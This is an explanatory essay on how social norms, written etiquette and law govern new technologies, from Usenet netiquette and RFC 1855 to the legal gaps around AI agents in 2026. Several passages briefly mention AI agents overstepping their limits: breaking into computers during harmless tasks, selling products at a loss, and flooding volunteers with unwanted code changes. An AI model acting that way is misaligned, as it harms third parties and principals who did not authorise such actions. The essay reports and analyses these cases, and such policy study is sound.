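# How social norms governed the early internet, mobile phones and genetic testing, and what could do the same for AI agents

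## What a social norm is, and what the law leaves open for AI agents

A social norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. New technologies often spread for years before a legislature writes a statute about them. Until then, norms help govern how people use them, along with professional codes, company rules and the settings that manufacturers choose. The early internet, the mobile phone and the genetic test all went through such a period, and AI agents are in one now. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, buying, posting or writing code, with little step-by-step direction. Some law already applies to agents, but much of their everyday conduct falls under no rule written for them.

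### Norms, conventions, codes and statutes

Queueing at a bakery is a social norm. A customer who walks to the front breaks no law, but the people behind will complain, and most customers would rather wait than hear it. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes two beliefs that lead people to follow such norms. The customer believes that other people queue, and that they think one ought to. Somebody who sees everyone pushing will probably push too, even if they all say people should queue.

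A convention is a shared practice that each person prefers to follow as long as others do, even if nobody would disapprove of their breaking it. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gives an example from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. One person had to ring back while the other waited, because if both rang, both found the line busy. The residents settled on the original caller ringing back, and anyone who ignored this practice couldn't resume the conversation.

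This difference decides how much policing a practice needs. Breaking a convention is its own punishment, but the queue-jumper gets bread sooner, so a norm needs some sanction behind it, meaning any cost that others impose on a rule-breaker, from a rebuke to loss of access. Roughly, a self-interested person keeps to a norm when p × s > g, where g is the gain from breaking it, p the chance that others notice and respond, and s the size of the sanction. (Plenty of people also keep to norms out of habit or conscience, which the inequality leaves out.)

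Etiquette is a set of norms about manners, often written down, such as waiting until everyone at the table has food before eating. A professional code is a set of written rules that a profession adopts for its members, such as the rule that doctors do not discuss their patients socially. A statute is a rule that a legislature enacts and the state enforces, such as the requirement to wear a seat belt. The same conduct can fall under several of these. For example, medical confidentiality is a professional rule and, in many countries, also a legal one.

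*Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), by the law professor Lawrence Lessig, argues that four things regulate behaviour: law, norms, markets and architecture, meaning the physical or technical make-up of a place or thing. With smoking, for example, the law forbids shops to sell cigarettes to children, a norm leads passengers to ask before they light up in somebody else's car, price limits how much people smoke, and the smell of cigarettes limits where they can smoke. On a computer network the architecture is mostly software. It differs from law and norms in its timing, because a password prompt stops an intruder from getting in, while courts and disapproving neighbours act afterwards. The four also work through one another, so the choice between norms and law is less clear-cut than it sounds. A cigarette tax is a law that works through the market, and a legislature can also order a change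 in software.

### Cattle in Shasta County

The best-known evidence that norms can take the place of law comes from ranching. Robert Ellickson, a property law scholar, interviewed residents of Shasta County in northern California about stray cattle and published the results in *Order Without Law* (1991). The law varied across the county. On "open range", a rancher whose cattle wandered onto a neighbour's unfenced land generally owed nothing for the damage. On "closed range", the rancher was liable even if he had not been careless.

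The economist Ronald Coase had used a quarrel like this one, between a rancher and a farmer, to argue in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the two would reach the same efficient arrangement whichever of them the law favoured. In his account their legal rights were still the starting point for bargaining, but Ellickson found that neighbours in Shasta County did not start from the law at all. On open and closed range alike, they followed their own rule that the owner of livestock is responsible for what the animals do. They kept a rough mental account of favours and offences, put up with small trespasses, and expected things to even out. When somebody refused to make up for what they owed, their neighbours turned to gossip, then to threats against the straying animals, and very seldom to a lawyer.

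Ellickson claimed only that norms serve the welfare of a group's members when the group is close-knit, meaning that members meet repeatedly and know each other's conduct. In the inequality, repeated meetings make s large, because a rancher with a bad reputation will need a neighbour's help again next winter, and shared knowledge makes p large. When cattle strayed onto a highway and collided with a car, people relied much more on the law, because the driver was often a stranger and an insurance company often handled the claim.

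One rural county is a narrow base for a general theory, but Lisa Bernstein's 1992 study of the New York diamond trade also fits it well. Diamond dealers avoided the courts and relied on reputation and their own arbitrators. Ellickson openly acknowledged that the theory has a limit. A close-knit group has little reason to develop norms against outsider harm, meaning harm to people outside the group. Nineteenth-century whalers, another of his cases, had effective norms about which ship owned a harpooned whale. Those norms prevented fights at sea but did nothing to stop the whalers from depleting the whale stock.

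### Three technologies ahead of their statutes

When the internet opened to the general public in the early 1990s, anyone with an account could send a message to thousands of strangers at almost no cost to the sender. A program could copy an entire website without the owner's permission. Congress had restricted advertising by fax in 1991, but it passed no statute on unsolicited commercial email until 2003.

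Mobile phones brought private conversations into public places. Train passengers, diners and theatre audiences had to listen to ringing and then to half of someone else's call. Legislatures passed laws on radio frequencies and, later, on holding a phone while driving, but almost none on how loudly or how long people could talk on a train.

Genetic testing let a doctor tell a healthy person about an illness that might be decades away. Predictive testing for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited disorder of the brain, began in 1986. One person's result also gave information about parents, siblings and children who had not asked for it. No statute specified whether a doctor should test a child or warn a relative. The United States had no general federal statute against genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers until 2008.

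Older law on trespass, nuisance and negligence applied to these technologies from the start, but there was no rule about the new conduct itself.

### What AI agents do, and the law that already applies

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe agents as software that perceives the world, reasons, and acts autonomously to carry out a user's instructions. Most of their examples are ordinary. A user asks for two weeks in Bora Bora, and within the hour the agent has booked and paid for the trip. A business owner has an agent write and publish posts on seven platforms, then puts it in charge of sales, where it sells the product at half its value. In a darker example, a user orders 200,000 false political posts that appear to come from many different people. Real cases are already close to these examples. Desai and Riedl cite a $1.8 billion company, described in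 a *New York Times* article in April 2026, whose chief executive used AI tools to set up the shop, generate the advertisements and handle customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, the chief executive honoured them.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Whether a principal must honour a mistaken price is partly a question of contract law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, allows automated systems to form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. It also lets people, under certain conditions, undo a typing mistake they made while dealing with another party's automated system. Errors by the agent itself are mostly left to the ordinary law of mistake. In Canada in 2024, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about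 a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Because the case was a small claim about a chatbot, it offers only limited guidance on agents that spend money.

The law of agency is an awkward fit for AI agents. It covers relationships in which one person agrees to let another act on their behalf and under their control. Software is not a person, cannot owe anyone loyalty in the legal sense, and has nothing to lose in a lawsuit. Desai and Riedl accept this and use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. They argue that application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that one company's software will accept from another's, already provide much of this prevention. An agent using an API can make only the requests it accepts. In Lessig's terms, this is regulation by architecture. The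 argument is persuasive for online payments, but less so for an agent that works through a website's ordinary pages, clicking and typing as a person would.

Statutes on computer misuse, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punish intentional access to a computer without authorisation. They plainly cover a principal who orders a break-in, but fit less well when the principal asked for something harmless and the agent broke in while doing it. Consumer law forbids businesses to deceive or treat customers unfairly whatever tool they use, and officials are testing its limits. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm to minors, using an earlier consumer-protection case against Meta as their template (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The OpenAI suit also concerns a chatbot, ChatGPT.

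Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, sort such problems into three kinds. A new technology can leave it unclear whether an existing rule applies, whether the rule still achieves its purpose, or which institution has the authority and competence to decide. AI agents raise all three doubts. With the mistaken price, it is unclear whether the existing rule applies. With the break-in nobody ordered, it is unclear whether the rule still achieves its purpose. Congress and the states are still working out who decides. Crootof and Ard add that a permissive approach puts the burden of getting rules made on the people the technology harms, and how well those people can organise depends on their numbers and political power. A volunteer who runs a small website, for example, is badly placed to lobby Congress.

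### Legislation in December 2026

Congress is considering three serious bills on advanced AI but has passed none of them. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan released a revised version in November (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026), but Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of it. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and have since produced a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release that Targeted News Service carried.

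Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system for evaluating advanced models, and a power to block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies. It bears most directly on agents, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of SAFE AI's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

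None of the three would override stronger state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" and objected that companies now "write their own rules". California and New York already have statutes on frontier AI, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both set a high threshold for catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that both definitions require the deaths, injuries or property damage to arise from a single incident. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. An agent that pesters strangers or overloads a small website falls far below that, and the federal bills also focus much more on dangerous models than on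 badly behaved ones.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, comes closer to everyday conduct. It requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own name, to design any system that deals directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate contracts or buy things. If a provider cannot tell in advance whether an agent will deal with people, the agent must identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. A notice only in the terms and conditions is not enough.

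The Commission also wants agents to disclose the person they act for. This would considerably help anyone trying to hold a principal to a norm, but its legal basis is weaker, because Article 50 itself only requires disclosing that the agent is an AI. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the statute means.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates for other parts of the Act in July. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the rules for "high-risk" systems, which carry the Act's heavier duties, will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most of those systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. For systems that were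 on the market before August 2026, that duty began on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirms.

Article 50 leaves two kinds of conduct open. First, the Commission excludes calls between machines whose output is not meant to reach a person, so Article 50 does not require a program that loads ten thousand pages from a small website overnight to identify itself to the owner. Second, where the duty applies, it covers only what the agent discloses, so an agent can identify itself correctly, name its principal, and still send a volunteer programmer forty unwanted code changes.

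## How a new norm takes hold

Without a statute, any rule against sending volunteers unwanted code changes will have to grow out of what people do and what they expect of one another. A smaller, hypothetical case shows the usual steps. Suppose a firm's staff start using AI assistants that listen to calls and take notes. One employee always tells everyone when the assistant is on, and after a few weeks some colleagues do the same. Later a manager forgets, and somebody asks, a little sharply, whether anything is recording. From then on most people make the announcement, partly because they see others do it and partly because they don't want to be asked.

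### What people expect of one another

*The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society*, sets out the conditions for a rule to count as a social norm. Enough people in a group must know the rule and the kind of situation it applies to. They must also prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think people ought to follow it (a normative expectation). For some people, those two beliefs are sufficient. Others conform only if they also believe that breaking the rule may bring a sanction.

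At the firm, the early announcements created the empirical expectation and the sharp question created the normative one. If nobody had ever complained, a new employee might have taken the announcement for a personal quirk. If management had only sent a memo, staff who then heard nobody make the announcement would probably have ignored the memo too.

In this account, people differ on how many followers of a norm are enough, and each person acts on their own estimate of how many there are. A norm can therefore exist even when hardly anyone is seen following it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, a starving community of hunter-gatherers whom Colin Turnbull described in 1972. They knew the norm of returning favours and organised their lives to avoid owing any. They mended leaking roofs at night, for instance, so that no neighbour could offer help they would then have to repay.

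People's estimates can also be badly wrong. When researchers in Oregon in the early 1970s asked landlords whether they would rent to an unmarried couple, all of them said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can keep a norm in place after most people have privately stopped believing in it. Bicchieri suspects that norms about private conduct last longest, because nobody sees the breaches, and that they may collapse quickly once the breaches become public.

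Expectations matter so much because following a norm, unlike following a convention, usually means giving something up. Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 4. A player who cares only about the money never cooperates, because not cooperating brings in more whatever the other player does. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation prefers to cooperate if the other player does, but not otherwise. When both players follow the norm, each one's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do, so the dilemma becomes a coordination game. The mathematics of coordination therefore also helps to explain norms.

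### The tipping point

Suppose the members of a large group are divided between an old messaging app and a new one, and each can use only one. Two people who both use the new app get a benefit of *a* from a conversation, two who both use the old one get *b*, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. If a share *x* of the group has switched and people meet at random, the new app is worth *xa* on average and the old one (1 − *x*)*b*. Switching pays when

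*xa* > (1 − *x*)*b*, which rearranges to *x* > *b*/(*a* + *b*).

The right-hand side is the tipping point. If the new app is three times as good (*a* = 3, *b* = 1), the tipping point is 1/4. At a share of 30%, just above that, the new app is worth 0.9 and the old one 0.7. If the two are equally good, the tipping point is 1/2. Anyone who switches before the tipping point ends up worse off, so the first adopters need some other reason to switch, such as principle or a liking for new things.

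Most people care less about the whole group than about the few people they deal with. *Cascading Behavior in Networks* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) applies the same formula to each person's neighbours in a network. In one example with 17 people, the payoffs are 3 for the new behaviour and 2 for the old, so a person switches once two-fifths of their neighbours have. Five people follow the two initial adopters, and then the spread stops because the remaining ten deal mainly with one another.

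Easley and Kleinberg describe two ways to restart the spread. One is to raise the new practice's payoff from 3 to 4, which lowers the threshold to one-third, and everybody switches. The other is to persuade one more person, chosen carefully. In the largest cluster of holdouts, persuading either of two people would bring over all seven members, while persuading either of two others would bring over nobody else. A close-knit group can thus keep its own practice for a long time while everyone around it does something different. The isolation that protects a new norm inside a group of programmers, for example, can also stop it from reaching the strangers who send them code.

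### When one person makes the difference

The formula gives everybody the same threshold, but people at the firm would have needed to hear different numbers of announcements before making their own. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) allows for this. Its example is 100 people in a square who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1 and will join once somebody else has started, one has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

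If somebody with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody in the square is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends there. The average threshold is almost the same in both crowds, but a newspaper would describe the first as a radical mob and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

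In Granovetter's general rule, *F*(*r*) is the share of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. If a share *r* has joined, a share *F*(*r*) will have joined at the next step, and the process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*. It stops at 100% in the original crowd but at 1% in the altered crowd, where only the first person to join has a threshold of 1 or lower.

The lack of a norm is therefore weak evidence about what people want. Ninety-nine people may be ready to adopt a practice and still be waiting for each other. Real groups are probably less sensitive to the exact mix of thresholds than this example suggests, though. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in what individuals do can reduce that sensitivity. In the altered crowd, if any one of the 99 bystanders joined on impulse, there would be two rioters, the people with a threshold of 2 would follow, and the riot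 would spread to everyone.

### Why people keep to a norm, and when they stop

Once a norm exists, some people will be tempted to break it. Fear of sanctions deters them only if *p* × *s* > *g*, where *p* is the chance of being sanctioned, *s* is the severity of the sanction and *g* is the gain from breaking the norm. Suppose a programmer can save 10 minutes by submitting an AI agent's work unchecked, and would give up an hour to avoid the rebuke. Fear of the rebuke then deters the programmer only if reviewers catch more than one in six unchecked submissions.

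The difficulty is that *p*, the chance of detection, depends on how many other people break the rule. Granovetter observes that the risk of arrest falls as a riot grows. In the same way, if reviewers can catch at most *k* breaches a day and *n* people commit one, then *p* is *k*/*n* for any *n* above *k*, and the condition becomes

*n* < *ks*/*g*.

With 20 catches a day, a 60-minute sanction and a 10-minute gain, the sanction deters people until breaches reach 120 a day. Above that limit, people who had behaved well out of caution have a reason to stop, which raises *n* further and makes each breach less likely to be caught. A norm can therefore seem stable for a long time and then collapse within weeks. Anything that makes breaches easier to commit without giving reviewers more time pushes a group towards the limit, and AI agents can do that.

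Sanctions only have to restrain people whom habit and conscience do not restrain, and Bicchieri stresses that much norm-following is automatic. It is much less clear what would take the place of habit and conscience in an AI agent whose user has told it to finish a job quickly.

### How small a minority can change a convention

Thresholds and payoffs are hard to measure outside a model, so in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) created conventions from scratch and then tried to overturn them. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired players saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own choices and their partner's, and did not know how many people were in the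 group. Every group soon settled on a single name.

The researchers then added confederates who used the same new name in every round. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the total, and all five attempts failed, with an average of only 6% of the other players using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the share was 25% or more, and a majority adopted the new name each time. Minorities of 25% to 27% converted between 72% and 100% of the other players. The largest minority that failed was 21%, and in one pair of groups, the attempt that succeeded had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

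This is lower than the 50% that the tipping-point formula, *b*/(*a* + *b*), gives when both names pay the same. The difference arises because the formula assumes that people can see what the whole group is doing, while these players knew only their own recent encounters. A model with a memory of about 12 rounds fitted their behaviour well. In that model, a player switches when the new name has come up in most of those 12 rounds. The chance of that happening is about one in 70 if a quarter of the group is pushing the name, and about one in 1,500 if only 15% are. Each player who switches makes it more likely that others will, so a committed quarter can gradually bring the total past a half.

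Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% figure can vary. A smaller minority would be enough to tip players with shorter memories. People outside the laboratory are often attached to the way they do things, but the researchers' model predicted that this would raise the figure only slightly. A bigger reservation is that the experiment tested only a convention, the name for a face. Nobody gained by breaking it or disapproved of those who did, so the experiment reveals little about norms that people are tempted to break.

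The result still matters for AI, because committed minorities are becoming easy to produce. Baronchelli (2024), one of the experimenters, notes in *Shaping new norms for AI* that critical-mass theory has trouble explaining how a movement reaches the required size, and that automated accounts could supply the missing members. If 100 automated accounts with a fixed position joined a forum of 300 people, they would make up 25% of the total.

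### Conventions among language models

Groups of AI agents can also form conventions without being told to. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a similar naming game with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Each group usually had 24 agents, all copies of one model. In each round, two random agents each chose one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five rounds but did not mention that it was part of a group.

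With three of the four models, groups of agents settled on a shared name by about round 15, where a round is roughly one turn per agent. Groups using Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of up to 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

The groups favored an option that their members did not favor when tested alone. Choosing between Q and M, individual Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, but groups of the same agents settled on M in all 40 runs. The cause was an asymmetry in how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had played M and then Q, and had failed to match both times, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next only 45% of the time. Over many rounds, this difference led the groups to M. A developer who tested agents one at a time on their first move would not have found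 the asymmetry.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing name. How many it took depended heavily on the model and on which name the group already used:

| Model | Agents in group | Needed to overturn the stronger name (M) | Needed to overturn the weaker name (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
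| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any outside pressure. The percentages are rough because they come from ten runs per condition, or three for Llama 3, but they vary far too much to fit a single rule such as 25%.

Critics objected that the models may simply have been repeating what they had read about such games in their training data. The original experiments offer partial evidence against this, because groups of Llama 3 agents also reached a biased consensus when the names were random six-character strings and when the researchers reworded the prompt. These results rule out memory of particular names, but not general familiarity with coordination games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that more work is needed. The dispute may not matter much to someone who has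 to deal with a group of agents, since the agents converge either way.

All four models are now well out of date. A follow-up, *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), used four other small models and again found that the results depended on the model and on the pair of conventions. In one case a committed 3% could move a group from one word to another, while moving it back took more than 63%. Sometimes a minority too small to impose its word directly could do so by way of a third word. As with the human players, these were conventions about arbitrary labels among identical agents, and no agent disapproved of another.

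### Whether AI changes too fast for norms

More broadly, Baronchelli worries that AI changes much faster than norms usually form. His paper uses "norm" for laws as well as informal rules, and describes three sources of new norms. Governments can legislate, bodies such as universities and journals can set rules for their own members, and norms can emerge from the bottom up. Models, experiments and data on language suggest that in the last case, several practices compete for a long time before people suddenly switch to one of them. Outsiders get little warning of the switch, and the winning practice may not be the best one.

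According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), studies of new social and political groups have found that norms can form quickly, even among complete strangers, and that old ones often end abruptly. Smoking in public without asking permission, for instance, went from normal to unacceptable. Academic publishing offers an early example involving AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of January 2023 Springer Nature, *Science* and *JAMA* had all ruled that it could not be an author.

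The authorship rule took hold quickly in large part because it was easy to enforce. Anyone can read a list of authors, so *p* is close to 1. Some journals also asked authors to disclose any use of ChatGPT in their writing. They could announce this rule just as fast, but Baronchelli notes that compliance with such policies is hard to verify.

Haste also has drawbacks. When institutions must react at once, Baronchelli argues, many copy whoever moved first or has the most prestige, and they write rules for the technology as it stands at the time. *Network Structure and Collective Intelligence in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2020) describes a model in which groups where a few members hold most of the influence can agree faster but tend to make worse choices. Bad rules can also last. Parliament took 31 years to repeal Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which limited cars to 4 miles per hour in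 the country and 2 in towns and required somebody to walk ahead with a red flag. A poor norm can persist even without a statute behind it, because each person has reason to comply while everyone else does.

People had more time to develop norms for the earlier technologies. Congress took about a decade to legislate on unsolicited commercial email and 22 years to pass a general statute on genetic discrimination. For most of that time, unwanted email changed little, and patients learned much the same thing from a test result. AI has changed faster. When Baronchelli was writing in 2023, universities were deciding whether students could use a chatbot for essays. Three years later, agents were booking holidays and running parts of businesses.

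Empirical expectations, one of Bicchieri's conditions, come from watching people behave the same way in the same kind of situation over a long period. If the situation keeps changing, past conduct becomes a poor guide, and people may not even agree that the old rule applies. A rule such as "check the chatbot's arithmetic" depends on what the software gets wrong, so it can be out of date within a year. "Tell people when a machine is recording them" depends on what bothers people, which changes much more slowly, so it can still apply however many new models are released.

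An AI agent's behaviour, however, can change overnight. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes how people adapt their behaviour to AI systems while companies modify them in response to feedback, regulation and new data. Neighbours in Shasta County learned over years what to expect of one another, but a person who has learned what to expect of an agent may have to start again after its next update.

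## Netiquette and other written manners

When a group gains new members too quickly to talk to each one, the obvious way to teach its customs is to write them down. Newcomers can read a written rule before they make their first mistake. An administrator, who runs a computer system and controls its users' accounts, can point to the rule when somebody complains. But a written rule does little if newcomers see everyone else ignoring it. The early internet had many written rules of etiquette, and its users learned how effective they could be.

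### From newcomer postings to RFC 1855

Usenet, which started in 1980, was a worldwide collection of discussion groups, called newsgroups, whose messages passed from one computer to the next. Nobody owned it, and *How to Use USENET Effectively* (1986) told readers that no central authority could force them to follow its guidelines. Experienced users posted guides like this for newcomers. One by Von Rospach, *A Primer on How to Work With the Usenet Community*, was circulating by 1991. It advised people to watch how others behaved for a couple of weeks before joining in, and to answer questions by private email, because otherwise dozens of people would post the same answer. Many newsgroups had their own file of frequently asked questions, or FAQ, which volunteers kept up to date.

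In October 1995, Sally Hambridge of the chip maker Intel brought these customs together in a single document. Hambridge (1995), in *Netiquette Guidelines*, drew on the primer and several other Usenet postings, and on the experience of a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes the internet's technical standards. The document is better known as RFC 1855, after its number in the Requests for Comments, the series in which internet engineers publish standards and advice. Hambridge's stated reason for writing it was that earlier users had "grown up" with the internet and understood how it worked, while the new ones did not know its culture. Its rules include these:

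- Wait overnight before sending an emotional reply to an email.
- Put the word "Long" in the subject line of an email of more than 100 lines.
- Never send chain letters.
- Read a newsgroup for one to two months before posting anything to it.
- If you are an administrator, investigate complaints about your users with an open mind, because somebody may have forged the address.

Some of the other rules, such as putting asterisks around a word for emphasis, are conventions that need no policing. The rule on chain letters does need it, and Hambridge warned that anyone who sent one would lose their network access. RFC 1855 could not enforce this, because only the sender's own administrator could close the account. Its first page states that it provides information and "does not specify an Internet standard of any kind". Even a real standard works differently from a rule about manners, because a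 program that ignores the technical standard for email may fail to deliver its messages, while a rude email arrives as quickly as a polite one.

Somebody also had to complain when someone broke a rule. Major, in *Norm Origin and Development in Cyberspace* (2000), points out that a user who punishes a breach bears the whole burden but gets only a small part of the benefit, so each user would rather leave it to others. A written rule makes complaining easier, because sending someone a reference is quicker than arguing with them about manners.

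### Written rules with an enforcer

Organisations with some power over internet users also wrote rules for them. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for the NSFNET backbone, a long-distance network that connected university and regional networks. This made it a gatekeeper, meaning someone who controls entry to a place, network or market and can attach conditions to it. *Re: access to and acceptable use of NREN networks* (Partan, 1992), a message to several mailing lists, reproduced the NSF's acceptable use policy. Under the policy, the backbone was for open research and education. Users could announce a new product for use in research but could not advertise it. The policy also ruled out paid consulting, ticket sales for sports events and extensive private business. The NSF settled any questions about how to interpret it.

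A funder can also change a rule without waiting for users to agree. According to *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, a message that quotes a report on a 1990 workshop, the draft policy in force from 1988 had limited the backbone to "scientific research and other scholarly activities". In June 1990 the NSF changed the limit to research and education. But the policy applied only to the backbone and lasted only as long as the funding. The NSF shut the backbone down in April 1995, and the commercial networks that took over had no reason to keep out advertising.

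Employers could enforce manners too. *Horses and Barn Doors* (Hambridge and Sedayao, 1993) describes how Intel learned to do it. When the company got a direct internet connection in 1989, its whole policy was a few settings in a router, the device that directs network traffic. System administrators disliked having a policy they could not read, and intruders got in. Intel later wrote a stricter access policy, mostly for administrators, but ordinary employees kept causing trouble by trying to log in to other people's machines.

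Hambridge and Sedayao explain that tradition and word of mouth carry no legal consequence, so Intel issued guidelines for all its employees in June 1993. One list covered conduct that could lead to discipline, from a verbal warning to dismissal, and included breaking into computers, leaking confidential material and sending chain letters. A second list covered good manners, such as not typing in capitals, and anyone who ignored it could lose internet access. The guidelines also barred employees from advertising Intel products, because that would violate the NSF's acceptable use policy.

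Reported incidents fell at the main access points after Intel introduced its new policies there, but Hambridge and Sedayao could tell from "gross violations of Netiquette" that many employees had not read the guidelines. They also found that people accepted a new rule most readily just after something had gone wrong.

RFC 1855 gave other organisations a text to copy. In Route Fifty's *RFC 1855 is a great base netiquette policy for your agency*, Walter Houser, a federal information manager who had helped with the document, urged US agencies to adopt it by reference and note any exceptions. He estimated that half of all internet users had come online within the previous year. IBM had drafted its own guidelines by January 1996, with sections on email and Usenet (IBM, 1996). *Internet Usage Guidelines in a Commercial Setting*, a paper from the same period, reports that written guidelines reduced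 work for managers, personnel staff and the postmaster, the administrator who handles email complaints.

### The September that never ended

Every autumn, American universities gave internet accounts to new students, and Usenet's regulars had to teach them the customs. Grossman (1997), in *The Year September Never Ended*, compares this to a small college town filling with rowdy newcomers once a year. In the popular story, America Online (AOL), a commercial service for home users, connected its subscribers to Usenet in September 1993, and newcomers then kept arriving all year round.

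Driscoll (2023), in *Do we misremember Eternal September?*, found that the story's dates are wrong. AOL opened its connection on 28 February 1994, but a Usenet user named Dave Fischer had already joked that January that September 1993 would be remembered as "the September that never ended", in a discussion where nobody mentioned AOL. Another service, Delphi, had connected in early 1993, but Grossman puts its membership at about 100,000, fewer than the students who arrived each year. AOL had about a million subscribers, the largest group of newcomers the network had ever had to absorb at once.

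The faster newcomers join a newsgroup, the larger the share of members who have not yet learned its customs. The number still learning is about the number who join each month multiplied by the months each takes to learn. If a group has 400 regulars, 50 people join each month and learning takes two months, then 100 members are still learning, a fifth of the total. If arrivals jump to 500 a month, the group soon has 1,000 members still learning, or 71%. A careful newcomer who reads the group before posting will then see mostly other newcomers' mistakes and may take them for the custom. The regulars also have ten times as many people to correct, so learning will probably take longer.

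One newsgroup, alt.best.of.internet, allowed only copies of good messages from other groups. Grossman reports that the rule worked well until AOL put the group at the top of a list of suggestions for its subscribers, who went there and posted greetings. Regulars angrily told them to read the FAQ without saying how to find it, and these replies took up more space than the greetings.

Finding the FAQ was harder than the regulars realised. A user named Edward Reid examined AOL's software and concluded that it caused much of the bad behaviour. The software had no search function and showed only a limited number of messages from a newsgroup, so the FAQ might not appear. It also confused private replies with public ones. Subscribers paid $3.50 an hour and had to read and write while connected, which encouraged them to hurry. AOL fixed most of these problems over the next two years.

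By then many regulars had a low opinion of AOL users. In late 1995 a member of the WELL, an online community in San Francisco, posted a blank message to an unfamiliar newsgroup from an ordinary address and received offers of help. A week later she did the same from an AOL address, and the same people sent her abuse. This was only one trial, and the group may have been less patient with a second blank message in a week, but the result fits AOL subscribers' complaints.

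Driscoll argues that Usenet failed the newcomers, who went on to build communities on the Web. He is right that Usenet already had a reputation for being unfriendly, but a million arrivals would have strained a friendlier place too. Its etiquette was already written down when AOL's subscribers came, but many of them never saw it, and RFC 1855 did not appear until 19 months after they arrived. Better teaching also could not have stopped people who knew the rules and expected to profit from breaking them, such as the two lawyers who flooded newsgroups with advertisements for help with green cards in April 1994.

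### Whether to admit using AI

People are now writing manners for AI, mostly for the office. In In the Meantime's *It's Not Illegal, But It's Rude* (2026), Bianca Wylie argues that much of what people do with AI at work breaks no law or company rule but still causes friction, because organisations have no agreed norms for it. Wylie wants organisations to develop those norms themselves instead of leaving them to technology companies. (In the Meantime sells workshops on AI etiquette.)

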